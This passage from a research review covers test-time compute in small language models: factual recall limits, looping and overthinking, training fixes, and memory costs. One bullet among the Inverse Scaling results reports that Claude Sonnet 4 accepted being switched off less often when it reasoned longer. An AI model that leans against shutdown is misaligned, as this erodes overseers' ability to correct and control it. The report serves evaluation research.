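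Using the same parameters more than once doesn't make room for more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of small models that pass each token through the same layers up to four times. This adds test-time compute without adding text. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But in controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped models were better at using what they had stored, for example on questions that combine several facts. With all four passes, the smaller Ouro model does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters, so looping saves memory more than compute.

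### Why computation can't supply a missing fact

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) state this limit as a theorem. They call a fact arbitrary if the question about it has a fixed list of possible answers, all equally likely, and other facts give no clue to which is right. An obscure person's birthday is close to arbitrary, since knowing a million other birthdays doesn't help predict it.

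Their theorem covers any method that works only with a fixed model. The method can ask the model as many questions as it likes, choose each one in light of the earlier replies, read the probabilities the model gives to different answers, and combine the results in any way. That includes long chains of thought, voting, and using the model to judge its own answers. Everything the method sees comes from the model, so

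I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; all the model's replies) ≤ I(A; model)

Here A is the correct answer and I(A; X) is the number of bits of information that X contains about it. If there are m possible answers and the model contains I bits about the right one, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model has no information about the date, the formula limits accuracy to 12%. That limit is loose, because the model can only guess, and a guess is right about 0.3% of the time no matter how much computation the model uses. If the model contains an average of 3 bits per birthday, perhaps because it learned roughly a third of them, accuracy can't exceed 47%.

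Few real facts are completely arbitrary, so a model can often guess better than chance. A person's name, for instance, may suggest their nationality. The theorem also limits only the most that a method can get out of a model. It doesn't determine how much of that a quick answer gets, and a model may contain a fact that it rarely produces.

The theorem doesn't cover a separately trained scorer, because the scorer has its own parameters. The 72-billion-parameter scorers in some of the earlier search experiments could therefore have identified facts that the small generator hadn't stored, but only if the generator happened to produce them.

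### Longer thinking and more wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, without search, on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. FACTS Parametric covers things that many people ask about. FRAMES questions often require several facts at once, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. For the five small models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait", as in *s1*, up to 12 times per answer. For the others, they used effort settings or token budgets.

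Accuracy hardly changed for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting but scored about the same on all three tests. The small models' scores went up and down without a trend. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models did improve, mainly because the lowest budget of 256 tokens cut their reasoning short. On SimpleQA, their gains stopped at 1,024 tokens.

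Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. The prompt told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise decline. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when it thought less.

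One FRAMES question asks for the main villain of a game that the developer of Tiny Tina's Wonderlands released ten years earlier. The correct answer is Handsome Jack. With low effort, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer. With high effort, it got the release year wrong, so it chose the wrong earlier game, and then it invented a villain, an alien ship called the Ark. It checked this several times against its own memory and an imagined wiki page, which added supporting text but no new evidence, and gave the Ark as its answer.

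Two models, including the small R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. In about nine out of ten SimpleQA cases where longer reasoning eliminated a wrong answer, the model declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

Voting had a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues took a vote among 15 answers instead of using one, accuracy stayed nearly flat for four of the five models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only four points on SimpleQA. But wrong answers became less common for all five, and by more than 15 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With Qwen3-8B, 97% of the wrong answers that disappeared on SimpleQA became "I don't know", presumably because its guesses differed from one attempt to the next. Voting is therefore a useful way to find out when a small model doesn't know something, though it rarely supplies the answer.

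### How thinking brings out stored facts

These tests mostly compared some thinking with more thinking. Test-time compute looks better when compared with no thinking at all. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, drawing up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half of them from a corrected version of SimpleQA. Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both sets and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on the SimpleQA questions.

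This is surprising because most of the questions ask for a single fact and leave nothing to work out. Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons for the gain, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra tokens help even if they are meaningless. They replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy with one answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the others. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching to reasoning mode. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers. But the benefit peaked at around 2,048 tokens of filler on the SimpleQA questions and then declined, and filler never fully matched real reasoning in coverage.

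The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. Across both sets, fact lists like this one raised coverage more than filler of similar length did.

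Related facts help more when they are true, however. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts in their reasoning reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably account for part of this gap, but some of it remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking those facts required a web search, and someone who can search the web could look up the answer directly.

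Some of the gain in coverage may come from lucky guesses at dates. The experiment also provides little evidence about small models, because the smallest model it tested had 32 billion parameters.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested smaller ones. They used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. These are the scores with one answer:

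| Model | TriviaQA, no reasoning | TriviaQA, reasoning | Natural Questions, no reasoning | Natural Questions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8% | – | 57.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning beats gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, so test-time compute can make up for some difference in size even on factual questions. But reasoning helps gpt-oss-20b just as much, and GPT-5.2 is far ahead of the other three models. The smallest model barely gains from reasoning, though its size may not be the only reason, because DeepSeek built it from a mathematics model.

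Zhao and colleagues found the same limit on rarer facts when they compared models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B stayed at 3% to 4% accuracy on SimpleQA, while GPT-5 rose from 20.1% to 41.4%. On FRAMES, where a model can combine better-known facts, the two Qwen models roughly doubled their scores, to 17.0% and 18.3%.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A short period of thinking can help a model recall a fact that it stores but wouldn't produce immediately. Thinking for longer then adds little, and if the model never stored the fact, the extra text mostly gives it more chances to justify a guess. A small model stores fewer of the rare facts that SimpleQA asks for, so thinking can recover fewer of them.

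Training can improve recall too, within the same limit. Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, which raised its score on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

### Recall and model size

Li's study, a preprint by a single author at the company Pine AI, measures how closely factual recall follows model size. After removing ambiguous questions, Li asked models 1,311 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

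Some of this close fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li used six models of increasing size to determine how obscure each question was, and dropped questions that a larger model got wrong and a smaller one got right. SimpleQA's questions weren't filtered this way, and its scores track size almost as well, but Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten models.

Thinking made a small difference by comparison. In 30 pairs of the same model with and without thinking, thinking raised the score in 18 and added 2.3 points on average. By Li's fit, a model would gain the same amount from about 40% more parameters. The benefit was largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure.

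Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, but Li found no clear improvement in how many facts they store. For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on Li's factual test rose by 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose by about two points a month at a fixed size. The factual gain could still be as high as four points a year, the top of Li's interval, which is about the gain from making a model 1.8 times as large. Li also scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so if newer models decline more often, the test may miss part of what they have learned.

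For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. Such a model can therefore store many facts while doing little computation per token.

Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often the fact appears in writing, as well as on the model's size. For well-known entities in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. Models also gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about years, but to less than 1% of questions about capital cities, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year.

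### Skilled work that mixes facts and reasoning

Most professional questions need both facts and reasoning. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025) tested 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models gave a quick answer to each question, then reasoned and revised the answer if necessary. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made almost no difference in biology and medicine, and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in law, 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. The contrast was especially large for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gained 22.3 points in mathematics and lost 12.4 in political science.

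Most of these models had no special training in long reasoning. QwQ-32B, which was trained for it, gained 10.5 points in law and 4.1 in history. Law questions require applying a rule as well as remembering it, so a model that knows the rule can benefit from working through the case. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the effect of reasoning ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 14.3, depending on the model.

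The small reasoning models described earlier show the same imbalance. VibeThinker-3B matched the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 on AIME 2026 but scored 12 points lower on GPQA Diamond, where a question may require both a fact about a molecule and a calculation that uses it. Programming tasks probably also differ in how much knowledge they require. A contest problem requires little beyond the programming language, while writing a program with an obscure library requires knowing the exact names and behaviour of the library's functions.

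Missing facts do more damage in long tasks. If a diagnosis depends on five separate facts and the model recalls each one 95% of the time, it recalls all five in 77% of cases. At 80% each, it recalls all five in only 33%.

### Looking facts up

The obvious remedy is to give the model a search tool or a collection of documents. The theorem then allows higher accuracy, because the documents contain information that the parameters don't. A person whose computer can't run a 70-billion-parameter model can still keep a large reference library on its disk. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that the models failed to recall.

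Zhao and colleagues tested how search changes the effect of extra test-time compute. They gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which describes its answers through scattered, indirect clues. When the model could search, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

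This supports search as a remedy, but only for one model, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. A model with 7 billion parameters might do worse at choosing search terms, recognising the relevant passage or combining several documents. Thinking might help it combine documents, since on FRAMES it helped both small Qwen3 models combine facts they already had.

Search also relies on some stored knowledge. A model can look up the treatment for a rare disease if it has the name, but given only a list of symptoms, it may not come up with an unfamiliar disease to search for. It also has to search when necessary instead of inventing an answer, and voting could help with that. If several attempts at a factual question disagree, the model probably hasn't stored the answer, and a search is likely to be a better use of compute than more attempts.

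## Overthinking, loops and falling accuracy

When a small model lacks a fact, longer thinking often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Extra tokens can also do harm in mathematics and logic, where the model may already have all the information it needs. On the soda problem, a model could reach 14 and then use 3,000 more tokens confirming it, which wastes compute but leaves the answer correct. It could reach 14, then decide to include the stray 3 and end on 11. Or it could write "so they drink 22 cans" repeatedly until it hits its token limit, and never answer. People often call all three overthinking, but they have different causes and remedies.

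Small models are more prone to these faults because they need more tokens to match a large model and, in several studies, misuse them more often.

### Why models loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) is the fullest account of looping. They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and drew 20 answers to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at 1 it samples tokens with the probabilities the model gives them.

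An answer counted as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser rule, ten tokens repeated ten times, mostly caught harmless repetition, such as a formula that a solution keeps using. These are some of the results at temperature 0:

| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
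| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Larger models loop less in both families. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the students' extra looping to errors in what they learned. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the 20 hardest problems and 13% of the time on the 20 easiest. The exceptions were Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on problems they could solve because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text.

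One problem asks for the chance that the last of six alphabetically sorted two-letter words contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text off where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

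Pipis and colleagues explain this with a proposition. Suppose that at some point in its solutions, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and repeats something it has already established the other 30%. The correct step differs from problem to problem. If the student can't distinguish ten such situations, and each of the ten correct steps is equally common in training, the best it can do is give each one a probability of 0.7/10, or 7%. Repeating an earlier statement looks the same in every situation, so it keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then picks the repetition, which brings the model back to the same point, and the loop repeats. In general, if the teacher repeats itself with probability p and the student confuses n steps, each step gets (1 − p)/n. At p = 30%, three confusable steps are enough to make repetition the most probable choice.

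Raising the temperature lets the model escape. At temperature 1, the student in this example repeats itself only 30% of the time, but it still takes the correct step just 7% of the time. If every other choice eventually leads back to the same point, the student needs an average of about 14 tries, while the teacher needs 1.4. Lower temperatures make both rates worse. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.6, a common recommendation for open models, the student would repeat itself 53% of the time and take the correct step about 5% of the time.

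The researchers saw the same thing when they trained a small network to navigate a graph with a hard choice among five paths. At temperature 1, its routes averaged 67.4 tokens and reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner's routes averaged 24.6 tokens and almost always reached it. The real student models also wrote longer answers than their teacher at high temperatures, even after the loops had mostly disappeared.

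Loops can also start without a hard step. In another version of the graph task, all five paths were equally good guesses, but the network gave some of them slightly higher probabilities, and its top choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive returns to the fork. With greedy decoding, it kept taking the same paths and reached the goal only 44% of the time. At every higher temperature tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time, with routes about as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the learned probabilities are nearly right, but only partly when they are far off. Intervening early also helps, because a model becomes more likely to repeat a text each time it does so.

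Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict this. Their test, LoopBench, has 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They count repeated digits and repeated statements separately, and the two behave differently:

| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements |
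|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Within each family, larger models repeat statements less often, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Repeated digits do not become less common with size, a difference that isn't visible in the totals. Training also matters, since a newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 repeated statements on only 6.3% of the problems, far less often than older distilled models with up to 32 billion parameters.

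Duan and colleagues found that bursts of words such as "But" and "Wait" often come just before a repeated statement, as the model retries without a new approach. That may be why adding "Wait" too many times sent s1 into loops. Higher temperatures made loops less common on LoopBench too, but repeated digits persisted even at temperature 1.

### Whether length causes the errors

Long answers tend to be less accurate than short ones, but hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) divided 960 answers to AIME 2024 from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model into fifths by length. Accuracy fell steadily from the shortest fifth to the longest. On hard problems, 88% of answers under 2,000 tokens were right, compared with only 0.6% of those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. But the short answers may have come mostly from the easier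 problems in this group.

Lee and colleagues then compared right and wrong answers of similar length. In the shortest fifth, wrong answers contained 14.6 recalculations of numbers per 100 words, and right ones contained 4.9. This comparison separates recalculation from length, but problem difficulty could still explain the difference, because a model may recalculate more on hard problems.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes that problem. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and measured accuracy at each rank. Each rank has one answer to every question, so the longest answers come from the same questions as the shortest. An answer may still become long because the model made a mistake early on, so Gema and colleagues also asked for different amounts of reasoning on the same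 questions. A fall in accuracy in this second experiment is better evidence that the extra reasoning does harm, although the models followed the requested budgets only loosely.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters, on tasks built to expose such failures. In the simplest, the model must say how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code in between. The answer is always 2. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. This happened both when the researchers asked for more reasoning and when the model chose how long to reason, so the length itself probably did harm here. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its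 longest, but it didn't fall when the researchers asked for more reasoning. R1's longest answers may therefore have been long because they had already gone wrong.

Other tasks brought out different failures:

- Some counting questions resembled a famous paradox. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution to a question whose answer is 1.
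- When predicting students' grades, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, although study hours were by far the best predictor. Showing it a few students with their grades largely corrected this.
- In logic puzzles with many clues, the longest answers tested one possibility after another and doubted sound deductions. All the models did worse in their longer answers, but the results were much less consistent when the researchers set the budget, so false starts probably explain part of the fall.
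- Asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with more. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose slightly, and most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

There was no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so these results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

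On ordinary contest problems, the usual claim is that accuracy rises with length, levels off, and then falls. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested this on two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a distilled version of R1. They used budget forcing to set the length of reasoning on the same problems, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were:

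| Reasoning tokens | R1 distilled, 32B | s1, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Accuracy on GPQA Diamond peaked at about 10,000 tokens. On MATH-500, the best length rose with difficulty, from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest, so a single budget for every question either wastes tokens on easy ones or cuts hard ones short.

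The rise is large and agrees with other studies, but the fall at the end is too small to rely on. Zhou and colleagues drew one answer to each of 60 problems at temperature 0, so accuracy could change only in steps of 1.7 percentage points, and 55.8% isn't a possible score. Their count of changed answers also looks wrong. It is supposed to cover all changes between a given budget and 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting budget rises, but the number of right answers that became wrong grows from 31 to 83. Using temperature 0 may also have added loops, since Pipis and colleagues found them in 37% of the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's answers at that setting.

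Zhou and colleagues also read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake.

The best evidence on how this varies with size comes from the MMLU study that compared quick answers with reasoned ones. Yang and colleagues measured how often reasoning spoiled a right quick answer and how often it repaired a wrong one. These are the figures for the ordinary Qwen models:

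| Parameters | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.8% | 29.9% | −3.9 points |
| 3 billion | 19.7% | 35.9% | +2.1 points |
| 7 billion | 11.4% | 36.5% | +4.0 points |
| 14 billion | 7.3% | 36.5% | +3.6 points |
| 32 billion | 6.8% | 33.9% | +1.5 points |

The smallest model started with 53.9% of its answers right. It changed 32.8% of those to wrong ones, losing 17.7 points, and corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers, gaining only 13.8. That correction rate is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, since MMLU questions have four options. From 3 billion parameters up, the share of wrong answers corrected hardly changes, while the share of right answers changed to wrong ones keeps falling. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, changed 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 54.6% of its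 wrong answers.

### One long answer or several shorter ones

Splitting the same number of tokens across several separate attempts avoids some of these faults. Pipis and colleagues describe a model that made a mistake in a divisibility problem, noticed a contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake several more times. The earlier text could influence each restart, whereas a separate attempt begins with only the question. Separate attempts can still fail the same way, because they share the model's learned errors. They also need a temperature above 0, since greedy decoding would produce essentially the same answer each time.

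The best way to divide a token budget depends on how many tokens each attempt needs. Zhou and colleagues report that the distilled model scores 54.9% with one chain of 16,000 tokens and 53.8% with one of 8,000, so splitting the budget in two lowers the accuracy of each attempt by only 1.1 points. Splitting it into 32 attempts of 500 tokens would lower each attempt's accuracy to 28.2%, a much larger loss for a vote to make up. The same limit may partly explain why GPT-4o fails to catch up with R1 by voting.

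Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ghosal and others that recommends parallel thinking over longer chains. Snell and colleagues found that revising answers in sequence worked slightly better, but they used a model trained to revise. For a reasoning model that already checks its work, separate attempts seem the better use of extra tokens, as long as each attempt has enough tokens to finish and a vote or a verifier can choose among them.

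### Remedies

The simplest remedy for loops is to avoid temperature 0. If answers merely run too long, a user can set a lower token limit. Stopping the distilled 32-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens instead of 16,000 lowers its AIME score by about one point. Stopping only when something goes wrong would be better, but it requires a reliable warning. Zhou and colleagues based warnings on a combination of signs such as hesitation and changing answers. When the warnings were set to catch 80% of the cases in which a right answer became wrong, about a quarter of them were false.

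Choosing the shortest of several answers can also help, as it would have for R1 on the counting task with five distractors. It saves tokens if the user runs the attempts in parallel and stops the rest when the first finishes. Five attempts stopped at 2,000 tokens each use 10,000, half as many as a single 20,000-token answer. But the rule fails for models whose longer answers are better, as Agarwal and colleagues found with Qwen3-32B on hard problems.

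An adaptive budget gives hard questions more tokens, but the system has to recognise which ones are hard. Models can misjudge this badly. In the counting task, irrelevant text made trivial questions look difficult, so the models reasoned for longer. Sun and colleagues recommend retrying at high effort only after an answer fails a check, which avoids guessing the difficulty in advance but requires a reliable check.

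Developers can also train models to stop sooner. Lee and colleagues compared several methods on the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| The same, with a bonus for short answers | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
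| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

Only correct answers receive the bonus, which is a maximum of 0.2 for the shortest one and 0.1 for one twice as long. The bonus lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.3 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, apparently because the model became worse at recovering from its mistakes.

Dr. GRPO corrects a bias in the ordinary method, which spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. Each token in a long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty. DASH, Lee and colleagues' own method, looks for answers the model commits to before finishing. If a solution to the soda problem reaches 14 and then changes to 11, ordinary training penalises the whole text. DASH gives some credit to the part that led to 14 and penalises the part that abandoned it. Reaching the right answer for the first time earns full credit, and each later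 confirmation earns less than the last.

With DASH, the model switched approaches 41% less often than with Dr. GRPO alone, but its answers were just as long, so the method improves how the model uses tokens but doesn't reduce how many it uses. Lee and colleagues claim in their conclusion that DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but their table shows that Dr. GRPO alone scored 2.8 points higher. Adding DASH to ordinary reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the four tests by 0.5 points for the Nemotron model, 1.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

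### Small models released in 2026

Some newer small models still loop. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (September 2026) reported that Qwen3.5-4B often repeated itself in long reasoning that began with a fixed prefix, especially on the tests where it did worst. The researchers counted repeated four-token sequences. This criterion is much looser than the one Pipis and colleagues used and could include harmless repetition, but the researchers also read the texts and confirmed that many were real loops. Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, a model trained with the same limit of 32,000 tokens, gave short answers to easier questions and long ones only in advanced mathematics, so looping depends on training as well as on length.

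Liquid AI, a company that makes models for phones and laptops, noted in its *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* announcement that training on written reasoning examples doesn't stop small models from looping. The company's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives there, leaving its other probabilities mostly unchanged. Liquid AI reports that on hard mathematics and programming prompts, looping in an early version of its 2.6-billion-parameter model fell from 10.2% of answers to 1.4%, and that test scores improved. If these self-reported figures hold up, training can remove most looping from small models without making them larger, although the models may still be unable to work out the next step.

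## Memory, hardware and running costs

A small model that reasons for 30,000 tokens takes more time on a chip than you would estimate from its FLOPs alone. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory. The cache holds data computed from the text so far and grows with every token, so doubling the length of an answer roughly quadruples the total cache reads. Chips calculate much faster than they read from memory, so reading can take up most of the time on a long answer.

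### The cost of rereading the cache

For *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan and colleagues built a cost model that counts both calculation and reading. In the notation used so far, k answers of L tokens each to a short question cost

k(2NL + rDL² + IDL²)

The first term is the arithmetic on the model's N parameters, as in the 2N rule, and it grows with parameters times length. The other two grow with length squared. The term rDL² is the arithmetic for looking back over the text, where D is the number of values the cache stores per token and r is the number of lookups that share each value. The term IDL² accounts for reading the cache, where I converts bytes into FLOPs and is the number of FLOPs the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte.

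A long question adds work because the model has to attend to it while generating the answer. Attempts that run together can share one read of the question's cache, but each has to read the cache of its own answer.

Small models have surprisingly large caches. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,768 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters and needs only 8 GB of cache for the same text. While a model writes an answer, its cache is on average half its final size, so the small model reads 1.75 GB of cache per token and the large one 4 GB. On Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, I is about 280 by the published speeds. The terms then come to:

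| | 64 answers from Qwen3-0.6B | One answer from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the parameters | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reading the cache, converted to FLOPs | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory for parameters and cache | 225 GB | 72 GB |

By the 2N rule, the 64 answers from the small model take about 1.2 times as much compute as the one from the large model. Including cache reads raises the ratio to about 27.

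Someone without 225 GB of memory can run the answers one after another, which needs less than 5 GB but takes longer. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, can read up to 1.8 TB per second (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*). At that speed, one answer from Qwen3-0.6B takes at least 54 seconds, and 64 in a row take 57 minutes. The card has room to run eight at a time, which cuts the total to 37 minutes because the eight answers share each reading of the parameters. A card with the same reading speed and enough memory for all 64 would still need 34 minutes, because nearly all the data it reads is in the caches.

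### When a larger model is the better purchase

This is why Sadhukhan and colleagues found that long reasoning is efficient only in Qwen3 models with at least about 14 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters in that family increases the cache by only 18%. By the 2N rule, an 8,000-token answer from the 14-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 28,000 tokens from the 4-billion-parameter one, which is enough for the smaller model to finish most problems. When cache reading is included, the same answer is equivalent to only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model. They found the same threshold for repeated attempts. Up to 14 billion parameters, it was more efficient to use a larger model and make fewer attempts.

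The threshold depends on how a model is built as well as its size. For the R1 distilled models it was 7 billion parameters, probably because the model of that size has an unusually small cache. The cache takes up 1.75 GB for 32,768 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3-8B and 6 GB for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model.

These results assume a B200 that serves many requests together. The requests share each read of the parameters, so the cost model leaves it out. The results for repeated attempts also assume perfect selection, which favours small models, but the assumption about large batches matters more. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that on local machines, reading the parameters can dominate the cost and smaller models may be the better choice.

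### Reading only part of the cache

One proposed remedy for the squared term is sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only part of the earlier text. If the model reads at most B cache entries per token, total cache reads for a text of length L grow with L times B instead of L squared.

It is hard to pick the right cache entries without reading them all. Sadhukhan and colleagues divide the cache into blocks and store each block's average. For every new token, the model compares its query with these averages and reads only the best-matching blocks. On AIME 2024, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary attention with about one-eighth of the resources. The simpler method of reading only the most recent text did much worse.

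Small models benefit most because reading the cache takes up a larger share of their running time. On servers with eight H200 chips, the method raised the estimated output of Qwen3-0.6B about 26-fold. This estimate is based on timings of single layers rather than a run of the complete system. It also uses the cache limit that gave the best accuracy on each problem, so users would probably gain less.

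Block selection reduces the time spent reading the cache but not the memory the cache takes up, because the model may use any block later and has to keep them all. It therefore helps little when the cache doesn't fit in memory.

### Fitting a model and its cache into memory

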